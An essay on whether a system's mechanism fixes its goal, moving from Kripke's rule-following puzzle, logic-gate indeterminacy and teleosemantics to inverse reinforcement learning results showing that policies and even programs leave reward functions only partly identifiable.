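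A person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's earlier answers fit both rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic is asking what fact makes it one rule rather than the other, not how the person could *know* which rule they were following.

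Kripke's sceptic has several objections to the reply that the person is disposed to say 125. People die, so they have no dispositions about numbers too long to take in during a lifetime. Asking what they would say with a larger brain and a longer life doesn't help, because nobody knows how such a person would behave. People can also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone might reliably answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would naturally say they are adding incorrectly, but if their dispositions define the function, they are correctly computing a different one. More generally, a disposition concerns only what a person will say, whereas a rule implies something about what they *ought* to say.

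The 8-bit adder avoids the problem about long numbers, since its complete list of outputs is finite and short, but it still has the problem about mistakes. The list includes 44 for 200 + 100, and nothing in the list shows whether that output is wrong.

Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess reconstructs from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016). Real machines break down. To say that a machine computes a function except when it malfunctions, we need to know what counts as a malfunction. In the step Burgess regards as most important, Kripke claims that an object malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to carry out, and that malfunctioning is not a physical property of the object.

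Suppose a fault holds the last binary digit of the adder's output at 0. The circuit can be described as a faulty adder that gives the wrong answer whenever the sum is odd, or as a working device that adds two numbers and rounds down to an even one, in which case freeing the stuck digit would break it. Examining the circuit would reveal why the digit never changes, but not which of these two functions it is supposed to compute. We can usually tell because we know that somebody designed the machine to add. Kripke contrasts this with a machine that just fell from the sky.

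Philosophers have tried to answer Kripke without appealing to a designer. Burgess discusses a reply based on David Lewis's view that some distinctions are part of nature whatever humans think of them. If addition follows such a natural distinction and quaddition does not, a machine whose outputs roughly fit both is adding. Burgess finds this reply unbelievable. Even if it works against quaddition, it helps little with the 8-bit adder, because ordinary addition and addition modulo 256 are both standard, well-behaved operations, and it is hard to see why one would be more natural than the other.

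In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) defends the usual definition of physical computation and holds that it needs only a small addition to escape Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. One might, for example, specify a circuit's normal operating conditions in physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and supply voltages. This would exclude a melted adder without mentioning what the adder was for. That seems a reasonable way to deal with breakdowns, but it doesn't exclude the answer 44, which comes from an undamaged circuit at room temperature.

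### A gate with two truth tables

The shopkeeper and the camera operator at least read the circuit's digits in a similar way. With a simpler circuit, it can be unclear which function a device computes even before anyone asks about mistakes.

A logic gate combines signals that are each either high or low. Suppose a gate gives a high output only when both inputs are high. If high means 1, it computes AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low means 1, the same gate computes OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

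| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

According to *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021), the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950. The paper concludes that there may be no fact about which function such a gate computes. This is a stronger claim than that the available evidence doesn't settle the question, because knowing everything about the gate wouldn't settle it either.

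Some functions avoid the problem because swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves them unchanged. NOT is one, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 under either labelling. A majority vote among three inputs is another. But Fresco and colleagues prove that such exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows, falling from a quarter of all two-input functions to one in 65,536 five-input functions. The calculation treats every possible truth table as equally likely, which is probably not true of the circuits that engineers build or that evolution produces, so it gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is.

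Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, accepts that the gate alone does not determine whether it is AND or OR, but denies that this makes its computation indeterminate. For Dewhurst, a computation is a pattern of physical changes, such as which input voltages produce which output voltages. The gate in the table has a mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. An engineer who found both gates in one machine could tell them apart without deciding what any voltage stood for.

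This makes computation a purely internal matter. Fresco and colleagues object that, on Dewhurst's view, an AND gate that runs on electricity and one that runs on water pressure compute different functions. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, the argument might imply that no two physical devices ever perform the same computation. He suggests either letting experts decide which physical differences matter or accepting that result. Accepting that result would undo much of Marr's scheme, which depends on different machines being able to run the same algorithm.

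Shagrir devised a harder version of the gate with three ranges of voltage. If both inputs are high, the output is high, and if both are low, the output is low. Any other combination gives a middling output. Suppose high always means 1 and low always means 0. An investigator who counts middling voltages as 0 will find that the device computes AND, and one who counts them as 1 will find that it computes OR. The two investigators group the voltages differently, so their disagreement is not just about which symbol to assign to a high voltage.

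Dewhurst holds that the computation is the full three-way pattern, and that any grouping into two is left to the user. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini allows that the device carries out several computations at once, and that the context determines which one explains the most. For Curtis-Trudel, the answer depends on a labelling scheme, and a system has a single computational identity once somebody has fixed that scheme.

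These philosophers disagree about what "computation" means, but none claims that the gate alone determines whether it computes AND or OR. Dewhurst makes computation depend only on the mechanism by defining it without reference to AND or OR.

### Whether the rest of the system settles it

Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, imagines a logic gate inside a robot arm, with pressure sensors on the left and right of the arm's gripping surface. The gate gives a high output when either input is high. If pressure produces a high voltage, a high output signals pressure on at least one side, and OR explains what the arm does. If pressure produces a low voltage, the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains what the arm does. Shagrir concludes that the meaning of the voltages determines which function the gate computes.

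In the *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the deciding facts are causal ones about which voltages reach the gate and how it responds, and that calling a voltage a representation of pressure is a convenient gloss. Egan seems right that an engineer could describe the wiring without the word "represents". But on either account, the engineer has to look beyond the gate, at the sensors and the arm, to know whether to call it AND or OR.

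Fresco and colleagues describe a real case, a nerve cell that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Its firing rate rises as an object approaches and peaks shortly after the object's image reaches a particular size on the retina. One part of the cell combines signals for the image's size and how fast it is growing. Considered alone, this part might be adding two numbers, or it might be multiplying two numbers whose logarithms the voltages represent, much as the relabelled adder does.

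Fabrizio Gabbiani and other neuroscientists studied the cell for more than 20 years. They found that simply adding speed and size could not reproduce its firing. Their evidence suggested that the cell's input branches take logarithms, though only roughly for size, and that a later stage reverses this by exponentiating the result. The whole cell therefore multiplies. Fresco and colleagues still regard the middle part as indeterminate, because with other neighbours it could contribute to a sum. They add that a sceptic could ask the same question about the neighbours, and that investigators may have to settle for relative answers, for example that this part multiplies *given* that its neighbours take logarithms.

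But the sceptic can't keep appealing to a part's neighbours once the whole system is included. If "mechanism" means everything inside a system, the locust's mechanism includes its eyes, the nerve cell and its legs, and together they determine which sights make it jump. The jump is a physical event that needs no label. The gate and the nerve cell are therefore mainly evidence that a part's function can depend on the rest of the system. They don't show that a whole animal's behaviour is open to reinterpretation.

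Artificial networks are a less clear case because many of them produce symbols. The dial-adding network outputs 23 scores, and its users decide what the scores mean. The CoinRun network outputs a choice of button, and the game determines what each button does. An investigator who had only the weights would know which screen images led to which button, but not that any button made the character jump.

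### Two perceivers with the same brain

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge began the debate over whole creatures in the 1970s, when they argued that physically identical people could differ in what they mean or think. Individualism is the view that a creature's psychological states depend only on what is inside it. Burge brought Marr into the debate in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), arguing that Marr's theory of vision is incompatible with individualism because it describes visual states by the things in the world that normally cause them.

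In Burge's thought experiment, thin shadows on a surface normally produce a certain state in a creature's visual system. Occasionally a thin crack of the same size produces it too, and Burge says the creature then mistakes the crack for a shadow. He then imagines a physical duplicate in a world with different optical laws, where no shadows of this kind occur and cracks normally produce the state. The duplicate correctly sees them as cracks. If Burge is right, a full description of the nervous system does not determine what the creature sees or when it is wrong.

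Gabriel Segal replied in *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989) that Burge had described the states too narrowly, because nothing the creature does depends on whether it has seen a crack or a shadow. Segal proposed that the state represents a *crackdow* in both worlds, his term for roughly a thin dark mark, whatever produced it. On his view, the creature in our world makes no mistake when it encounters a crack.

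Segal's reply saves individualism in this example by attributing fewer errors to the visual system. It would be a mistake to push this strategy all the way, because if a state represented whatever happened to cause it, a visual system could never misrepresent anything. Segal does not have to go that far, but anyone who holds that the nervous system alone determines what a creature sees needs a principle for where to stop. A retina that responds to a blow on the head with a flash of light has presumably got something wrong, but we could not tell that from a list of what makes it respond.

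Martin Davies, in *Individualism and Perceptual Content* (1991), applied the argument to components instead of whole creatures. He imagined a part of the visual system, the *visex*, with an exact physical duplicate, the *audex*, in an auditory system. Marr's edge filter, which marks where a row of numbers changes fastest, illustrates the idea. It marks the likely edge of a cup when the numbers are brightness values across an image, and the likely start of a footstep when they are the loudness of a sound at successive moments. Because the two filters are physically identical, swapping them would not affect either animal.

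Burge's side holds that the filters represent different things and that a theory of perception should distinguish them. Egan disagrees with the second claim, reading the theory as specifying only a mathematical function. On this reading, the visex and audex compute the same function, and a scientist mentions edges and footsteps only when explaining how that function is useful to an animal.

Egan, however, rejects Segal's view that internally identical systems must represent the same things. In a precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that the same kind of mental state could have had a different content, or none. Egan therefore agrees with Burge that content can vary between duplicates, and with Segal that Marr's computational theory can be limited to what is inside the head. These positions are compatible because Egan does not treat content as part of the computational theory.

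The swapped filter has the same weakness as the logic gate when used as evidence about whole systems. The two filters are in different animals, and a complete account of either animal would show whether its filter receives signals from an eye or an ear. Burge's duplicates are a stronger case because they are physically identical from the skin inward.

### What the parts were selected for

If a mechanism doesn't determine which of its outputs are mistakes, its history might. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in papers from the 1990s, developed the view that a biological part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. The view also explains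 how a heart can fail. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped.

This would solve Kripke's problem for a machine that evolution produced. A brain would be supposed to run a program if running it helped the creature's ancestors to survive and reproduce. Burgess disagrees. He thinks Darwinians can say that the heart moves blood around the body, but not that it is *for* moving blood, because natural selection involves no agent and no intention. A defender of selected functions would reply that functions don't require intention. On this view, a part is supposed to do whatever explains why it exists, which is enough to distinguish the heart's pumping of blood from the sound it makes. It is doubtful whether this is also enough to make a failed heart *wrong* in the sense that Kripke's sceptic demands.

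The standard test case is the frog, whose retina contains the cells that Barlow compared to bug detectors. A frog will snap at a passing fly, but also at a small dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it. It is unclear whether the frog has made a mistake:

- On Millikan's account, the signal that triggers the snap represents a fly, or more exactly food. Snapping helped earlier frogs because it put food in their stomachs, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it.
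- On Neander's account, the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The frog has represented the pellet correctly and been unlucky.

Both descriptions fit the frog's evolutionary history. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, so selection for catching one also favored catching the other. Neander's description suits a physiologist looking for faults, because a vet would not diagnose an eye disease in a frog that snapped at pellets. Millikan's suits an explanation of why frogs have the reflex, because swallowing pellets never helped frogs survive. The choice between them depends partly on what an investigator wants to explain, so evolutionary history alone does not settle it.

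### A duplicate without a past

The best-known objection to historical accounts comes from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), though Davidson was sympathetic to the idea that a thinker's past matters. Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's matter into an exact copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to start work on an article.

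If functions come from selection, the copy's heart has no function and its eyes are not for seeing, because neither has a history of selection. If the content of a thought also depends on history, the copy is not thinking about philosophy or anything else, at least at first. Many people find this absurd. A cardiologist would treat an irregular heartbeat in the copy exactly as in the original, whatever its history.

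Defenders of the historical view generally accept the result. They say their theory explains functions in creatures that actually exist, and that intuitions about a freak accident are poor evidence about biology. This is a fair defence of a theory of hearts. It also means accepting that someone can predict everything the copy will do, including how it will respond to treatment, without knowing whether its parts have functions.

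Training is at least loosely like selection, since it adjusts a network's weights according to which outputs did well. If training gives a network its functions, two networks with identical weights could have different functions. Independent training runs would almost never reach the same weights by chance, but it is easy to construct a case where they must.

Imagine training a CoinRun network twice, with the same starting weights, the same levels in the same order and the same random choices. One run awards 10 points when the character touches the coin, and the other awards 10 points when the character reaches the exact spot at the right-hand end where the coin always sits. Both runs award the points at the same moments, so they make the same adjustment to every weight. The resulting networks are identical, even though they were trained on different objectives.

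If we move the coin, the two networks will still behave alike, because their weights are identical. If both run to the right-hand end, someone who takes training to determine function could say that the coin-trained network has failed and the position-trained network has succeeded. The training histories support this distinction, since touching the coin triggered the reward in one run and reaching a position triggered it in the other. But neither examining the weights nor running the networks on test levels would reveal it. The distinction would matter to someone grading the networks, or to someone who resumed training with the original reward programs and the coin in its new place, since the two programs would push the weights in different directions.

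A copied file of weights is less puzzling because it comes from the trained network. On a historical account, it can inherit the original's functions, much as a young frog inherits its parents'. The closest equivalent to Davidson's copy would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match the trained network's. It would play the game just as well but would have no training objective.

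### Mechanism, surroundings and history together

One could respond to all these examples by saying that mechanism, environment and history together fix the objective, even if the mechanism alone does not. This is hard to deny as a claim about what fixes the objective. If two systems have the same insides, surroundings and past, including everything their designers intended and their users expect, it is hard to see what could make their objectives differ.

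But this does not show that either system has a single, definite objective. Millikan and Neander could agree on all the facts about the frog's cells, the insects in its pond and its ancestry, and still disagree about whether a pellet fools it, because they have different theories of how such facts determine what a signal represents. Kripke's sceptic would add that no set of facts about a speaker's behaviour, mind or community determines what the speaker means.

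Environment and history can also imply different tasks for the same mechanism, and listing both as ingredients doesn't settle which should take priority. Suppose a factory builds an 8-bit adder for tills, and a camera maker buys it second-hand. An output of 44 is still a mistake if the adder's history determines its task, but is now correct if its present use does. Most people would probably go by present use for an adder, but Burge's duplicates are harder. If one of them moved to the other's world, it isn't obvious how soon it would stop mistaking cracks for shadows and start seeing them as cracks.

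The thought experiments support a narrower claim than romeostevensit's claim that algorithms do not determine goals. They show that a mechanism does not by itself determine which of a system's outputs are mistakes, so it does not by itself determine the system's task. The two CoinRun runs show that it does not determine the training objective either. The examples do not show that identical systems could respond differently to the same physical inputs.

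A represented goal both steers behaviour and stands for an outcome. The mechanism determines how the goal steers behaviour, but what the goal stands for may depend on the surroundings, if Burge is right, or on the past, if Millikan is. Two identical networks might therefore differ in whether "the coin" correctly names their goal. But apart from any randomness in how they choose their moves, there could be no game level in which one went to the coin and the other ran past it.

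## Mathematical results: recovering an objective from a complete policy or program

If any two systems with the same mechanism respond alike to every input, then a system's mechanism determines its policy, the rule for what it does in every situation. How much of an objective follows from a complete policy is a mathematical question, and engineers, economists and computer scientists have answered a good deal of it. They usually state the objective as a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, or as a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

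### A robot with two states

Imagine a cleaning robot that is always either in the hall or at its charging dock. At each step it can stay or move. Its policy is to move when in the hall and stay when at the dock.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the dock and nothing for each step that ends in the hall. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a larger discounted total from any starting state. Staying at the dock earns 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2. Leaving and coming straight back earns nothing at first and then half of 2, for a total of 1. From the hall, moving to the dock at once earns 2, and waiting a step first earns 1. The robot's policy is therefore optimal.

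Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a policy to the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes some useless reward functions. For example, if every step earns the same reward, whether 0 or 3, all policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal.

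Ruling out constant rewards doesn't solve the problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that one can assign an arbitrary number, called a potential, to each state and use it to change the rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The new reward for a step from state s to state s′ is the old reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, here 0.5. Giving the hall a potential of 0 and the dock a potential of 4 has this effect:

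| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Move from the hall to the dock | 1 | 3 |
| Stay at the dock | 1 | −1 |
| Move from the dock to the hall | 0 | −4 |

The robot originally received a reward for being at the dock. It now receives a reward for arriving and a penalty for every step it remains. Staying is still the best action at the dock, with a total of −2, against −3 for leaving and coming back. Both totals are 4 lower than before because the potentials cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the negative of the starting state's potential, which is the same for every plan.

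Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. If the environment is known, other changes can also be safe. In the robot's two-state world, for example, changing the original reward for leaving the dock from 0 to −100 would leave the same policy optimal.

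### Kalman's inverse problem

Control engineers encountered the same difficulty much earlier. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the performance indices (cost functions) for which a given control law is optimal.

A thermostat illustrates the problem. Let x be how many degrees too warm a room is, and let u be the change the thermostat makes, so the next value of x is x + u. The thermostat follows the rule u = −0.5x. A room that starts 8 degrees too warm is 4, 2 and 1 degrees too warm at the next three steps.

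This rule minimises the sum over all steps of 0.5x² + u², a cost that penalises both discomfort and effort. To check this, suppose the lowest possible total cost from x is x². The thermostat should then choose the u that minimises the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from the next state:

0.5x² + u² + (x + u)².

The slope with respect to u is 2u + 2(x + u), which is zero when u = −0.5x. Substituting this u gives 0.5x² + 0.25x² + 0.25x² = x², as supposed.

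The same rule also minimises the sum of 0.75x² − xu + u². Here the lowest total is 2x², so the quantity to minimise is 0.75x² − xu + u² + 2(x + u)². Its slope in u is 3x + 6u, which is again zero at u = −0.5x, where the quantity equals 2x².

This cost can be rewritten as 0.5x² + (u − 0.5x)², so in a warm room, the action with the lowest immediate cost is to heat the room further. The thermostat cools the room only because staying far from the target would lead to high costs later. Under the other cost, 0.5x² + u², the action with the lowest immediate cost is to do nothing. The two costs still have the same optimal policy, because this one equals one and a half times the other minus half the change in x² from one step to the next. This is the potential trick again, without discounting.

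The inferred objective also depends on the room. Suppose the thermostat is in a larger room, where its actions have half the effect, so the next value of x is x + 0.5u. The rule u = −0.5x now minimises the sum of x²/3 + u². The lowest total is 4x²/3, and the slope of u² + (4/3)(x + 0.5u)² with respect to u is (4/3)x + (8/3)u, which is zero at u = −0.5x. An engineer who considered only costs made up of x² and u² would therefore infer from the same rule that discomfort had half the weight of effort in the small room and a third in the large one.

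Moving the thermostat to another room and watching what it does would distinguish the two costs only if it recalculated its rule for each room. In the large room, the best rule is about u = −0.59x for the cost 0.5x² + u², and about u = −0.64x for the cost 0.75x² − xu + u². A thermostat with a fixed rule keeps using u = −0.5x in every room, so moving it provides no evidence for either cost.

A policy can still rule out some objectives if the investigator restricts the candidates. In the small room, u = −1.5x takes a room that is 8 degrees too warm to 4 degrees too cold. An action of −0.5x would leave an error of the same size with a third of the effort, so no cost that adds positive multiples of x² and u² can make the overshooting rule optimal. Kalman derived conditions of this kind for linear systems with a single control variable. But Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost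 may also include a product of x and u, every linear system whose control depends only on its present state is optimal for some quadratic cost. For the thermostat, (u + 1.5x)² is such a cost, because it reaches its minimum of zero whenever u = −1.5x.

### Trading beliefs against losses

Systems that act under uncertainty have a further ambiguity, because their behavior depends on both the probability they assign to each outcome and how bad that outcome is.

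A smoke alarm might go off whenever its sensor reading is more than twice as likely with a fire as without one. This rule would be best for a designer who expected one fire for every 100 occasions without a fire and thought a missed fire 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At the threshold, the odds of a fire are 2 to 100, or 1 to 50, so sounding the alarm and staying silent are equally good. The rule would also be best for a designer who expected one fire for every 1,000 such occasions and thought a missed fire 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold depends only on the prior odds of a fire multiplied by how many times worse a missed fire is than a false alarm. That product is 0.5 in both cases, so the two designers' alarms would agree on every possible reading.

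The general result is the complete class theorem, which grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) states it as follows: every admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and losses. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. The paper adds that the combination is never unique. The alarm example suggests why. If we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number and divide the losses in that state by the same number, the expected losses keep their order. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* uses this equivalence to replace reward functions with prior beliefs about how one state follows another, which produce the same behaviour.

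How serious this is depends on what else the investigator is willing to assume. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, studied experiments in which people look at a tilted bar and report its angle. Their model has three parts: the precision with which the visual system encodes each angle, the person's expectations about which angles are common, and a loss that grows with some power p of the error. The precision can be recovered from the reports. But if every trial has the same small amount of sensory noise, a person with exponent p₁ and prior P₁ gives the same reports as one with exponent p₂ and a prior proportional to

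P₁(θ) · J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4),

where J(θ) measures the precision at angle θ. (The formula needs a small adjustment for people who always report the single most probable angle.) Suppose J is four times as large for vertical bars as for slanted ones. Someone who expects all angles equally and has a squared-error loss will then be indistinguishable from someone who expects vertical bars twice as often as slanted ones and has a fourth-power loss.

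Varying the noise, for instance by showing the bar for a shorter or longer time, usually removes this ambiguity, because different combinations of prior and loss predict different changes in people's biases as the noise changes. The experimenter doesn't need to know how large the noise is. This is consistent with the complete class theorem because Hahn and colleagues assume that an error of a given size is equally bad at every angle, which excludes the losses that could compensate for an arbitrary change in the prior. The assumption is reasonable for tilted bars, but the researchers did not infer it from people's reports.

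In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) drop such assumptions. They let an investigator attribute to a system any goal and any beliefs about its environment, and define the goal as a success that the system tries to achieve at least once. Every deterministic policy is then the uniquely best policy for some combination of goal and beliefs, and usually for many combinations that have little in common. For example, an investigator can always attribute to the system the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible.

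The result means that optimal behaviour cannot distinguish agents from other systems, because any deterministic system's behaviour is optimal for some goal. But McGregor and colleagues consider some attributions of goals and beliefs better than others. They suspect it is rarely, if ever, useful to explain an agent by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. Their framework cannot yet rank attributions, but they think the limits on what a system can compute may provide a way to do so.

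### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The results so far mostly assume that the system acts optimally given its beliefs, but people often don't. A chess player who loses was probably not trying to lose, and an investigator who assumed perfect play would infer the wrong goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, laziness and bias. An investigator who knows the complete policy π looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

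Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. For the cleaning robot, which moves from the hall and stays at the dock, the possible pairs include:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always returns this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for moving from the hall, 1 for staying at the dock and 0 for anything else;
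- a planner that takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, with all those rewards made negative.

More observation wouldn't help, since the investigator already knows everything the robot would do. The ambiguity could also lead an assistant to serve a person badly. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the assistant adopts, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward function. The assistant cannot rule out that this is the person's actual reward function.

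The paper's main argument is that an investigator cannot rule out these contrived pairs by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the simplest planner and reward for some person take a million bits to describe. Running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy. A few hundred more bits might be enough to turn that policy into a table that rewards the person for whatever they do, and to add an instruction to pick the highest reward. The contrived pair would therefore take at most a million and a few hundred bits, so it is always among the simplest.

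The same reasoning applies to reversing the sign of the reward. If a planner p and a reward R explain a person's behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of any reward and then applies p. The flip takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants to be happy and is fairly good at it from one who wants to be miserable and is correspondingly bad at it.

A pair's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages a contrived pair is very long and the right one is a single character. Their results apply to languages that can briefly express operations such as flipping a sign, which seems a fair requirement.

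They also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some change their minds about what was rational when they hear an argument. These complications make the claim plausible for humans. It is less plausible for a simple machine that really plans towards a goal, because a description of its planner and reward may be the shortest description of its policy. The reasonable pair and the contrived ones would then be about equally simple.

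People can work out what others want, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation alone. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

### How much ambiguity remains

If the investigator knows how a policy depends on the reward, they can calculate the remaining ambiguity about the reward exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does this for many kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a known environment.

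| What the investigator knows completely | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every equally good action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A policy that makes worse mistakes less often, by a known formula | Differences of potentials, and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that can never happen |

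Mistakes are informative because they are less frequent the more reward they lose. For the cleaning robot in the hall, moving is worth 2 and waiting a step is worth 1. Under the usual formula, a robot that sometimes errs would move about 2.7 times as often as it waited. If all the rewards were doubled, it would move about 7.4 times as often as it waited. A robot that never errs would behave the same way in both cases.

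Much of this ambiguity makes no difference for reproducing the behaviour in the same environment, but it can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so half its attempts to leave the hall fail. One reward function gives 2 for success and 0 for failure, and another does the reverse. An attempt receives 1 on average under either, so Skalse and colleagues would count the two functions as indistinguishable even to someone who knew the exact long-run value of every action. If the wheels are repaired and every attempt succeeds, each attempt receives 2 under the first function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the effects of enough actions change, the earlier evidence places essentially no constraint on the rewards the learned function assigns in the new environment. This result requires rewards that can depend on how an action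 turns out.

The coin and position rewards in the two imagined CoinRun runs are a similar case, since they differ only in situations that never occurred in training.

Recent work has made these limits more precise without removing them. Most of it concerns "soft" optimal policies, which balance reward against variety in their choices and therefore take every action at least occasionally. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a closed-form expression for all the reward functions that could produce such a policy. An investigator can assign any long-run value to each state at each time before the end, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy.

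Choosing zero for every value makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), this reward function explains the policy. If a robot moves nine times out of ten, the reward is log 0.9, or about −0.11, for moving and log 0.1, or about −2.30, for staying. This reward is mathematically valid but especially uninformative, because it only restates how often the robot does each thing.

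*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that even with richer data from the same environment, rewards for actions remain ambiguous up to a potential. It also gives an exception. In some environments, an investigator who assumes that rewards depend only on the state can recover the reward function from the policy, up to an added constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential result from finite lists of states to much more general state spaces, so the ambiguity is not limited to small examples like the robot. For games, where each player's best policy depends on the other's, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that recovering a player's exact reward from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible. Its goal is instead to find a reward that would lead the player to respond in roughly the same way.

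Evidence from several environments can reduce the ambiguity about a system's objective, as the example of the thermostat that recalculates its rule suggests. But this works only if the system pursues the same objective in each environment and adapts its policy to each one. Whether it does depends partly on its mechanism.

### What reading the program adds

A policy does not specify how a system chooses its actions. Many programs can produce the same policy, so the theorems about policies do not show that a *program* fails to determine its objective.

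A hypothetical robot moves in a corridor with five positions. It goes right from positions 1 to 4 and stays at position 5. One program for this robot is a lookup table with five instructions: right, right, right, right, stay. Another program stores a score for each position (0, 0, 0, 0 and 1) and a map of where each action leads. At each step, it uses the map to find the shortest route to the reachable position with the highest score, then takes the first step of that route.

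The programs produce the same policy, but they respond differently to internal changes. If an engineer moves the 1 from position 5 to position 1, the search program will send the robot left from every other position. Changing one entry in the lookup table affects what the robot does at only one position. If someone wires the motors backwards, so that "right" moves the robot left, and corrects the search program's map, that program will choose "left" and still reach position 5. The lookup table has no map to correct, so it will keep the robot at the wrong end of the corridor.

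The search program therefore represents a goal, unlike the lookup table. Someone who knew only the policy could not tell which program was running, but could find out quickly by reading the code.

Scores in a program represent an objective only if they belong to outcomes and the program uses them to choose among actions. A third program might store a 1 for "go right at position 2", a 1 for "stay at position 5" and so on, with 0 for everything else, and always take the action with the highest score. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner with rewards copied from the policy. Although it maximises scores, it is only the lookup table in another form, and it would still choose "right" if the motors were reversed.

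Reading the search program settles several questions that its policy leaves open. The table in the program is not constant, which rules out a constant reward, although one would also make the policy optimal. The program also doesn't use any of the other rewards that could be made by adding potentials, which would favour the same actions. The map is part of the program, so the investigator doesn't have to guess what environment it assumes. And since the scores are separate from the search, the investigator can put in other scores and see what the robot does. This shows how the planner treats rewards other than the actual one, information that Armstrong and Mindermann's investigator lacked with only the policy.

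The sign and size of the stored numbers are still matters of convention in this program. It could store −1 for position 5 and 0 for the rest, and look for the lowest number instead of the highest. Engineers could call the numbers scores or costs. Even a single circuit can be read either way, provided that an investigator who reads every stored number as its negative also reads "pick the larger" as "pick the smaller". Both readings put position 5 first, so the sign does not affect where the program steers the robot. A score of 100 would also work just as well as a score of 1.

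A represented goal is by definition something that a system steers towards, and only this definition rules out saying that the robot hates position 5 and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Nothing in the code contradicts that description, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. The definition seems harmless for the corridor robot, but it would be a poor guide to a smoker who wants to quit and keeps buying cigarettes, whose brain may contain several conflicting evaluations. Reading such a mechanism might reveal each evaluation and how it affects behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide which of them to call the person's goal.

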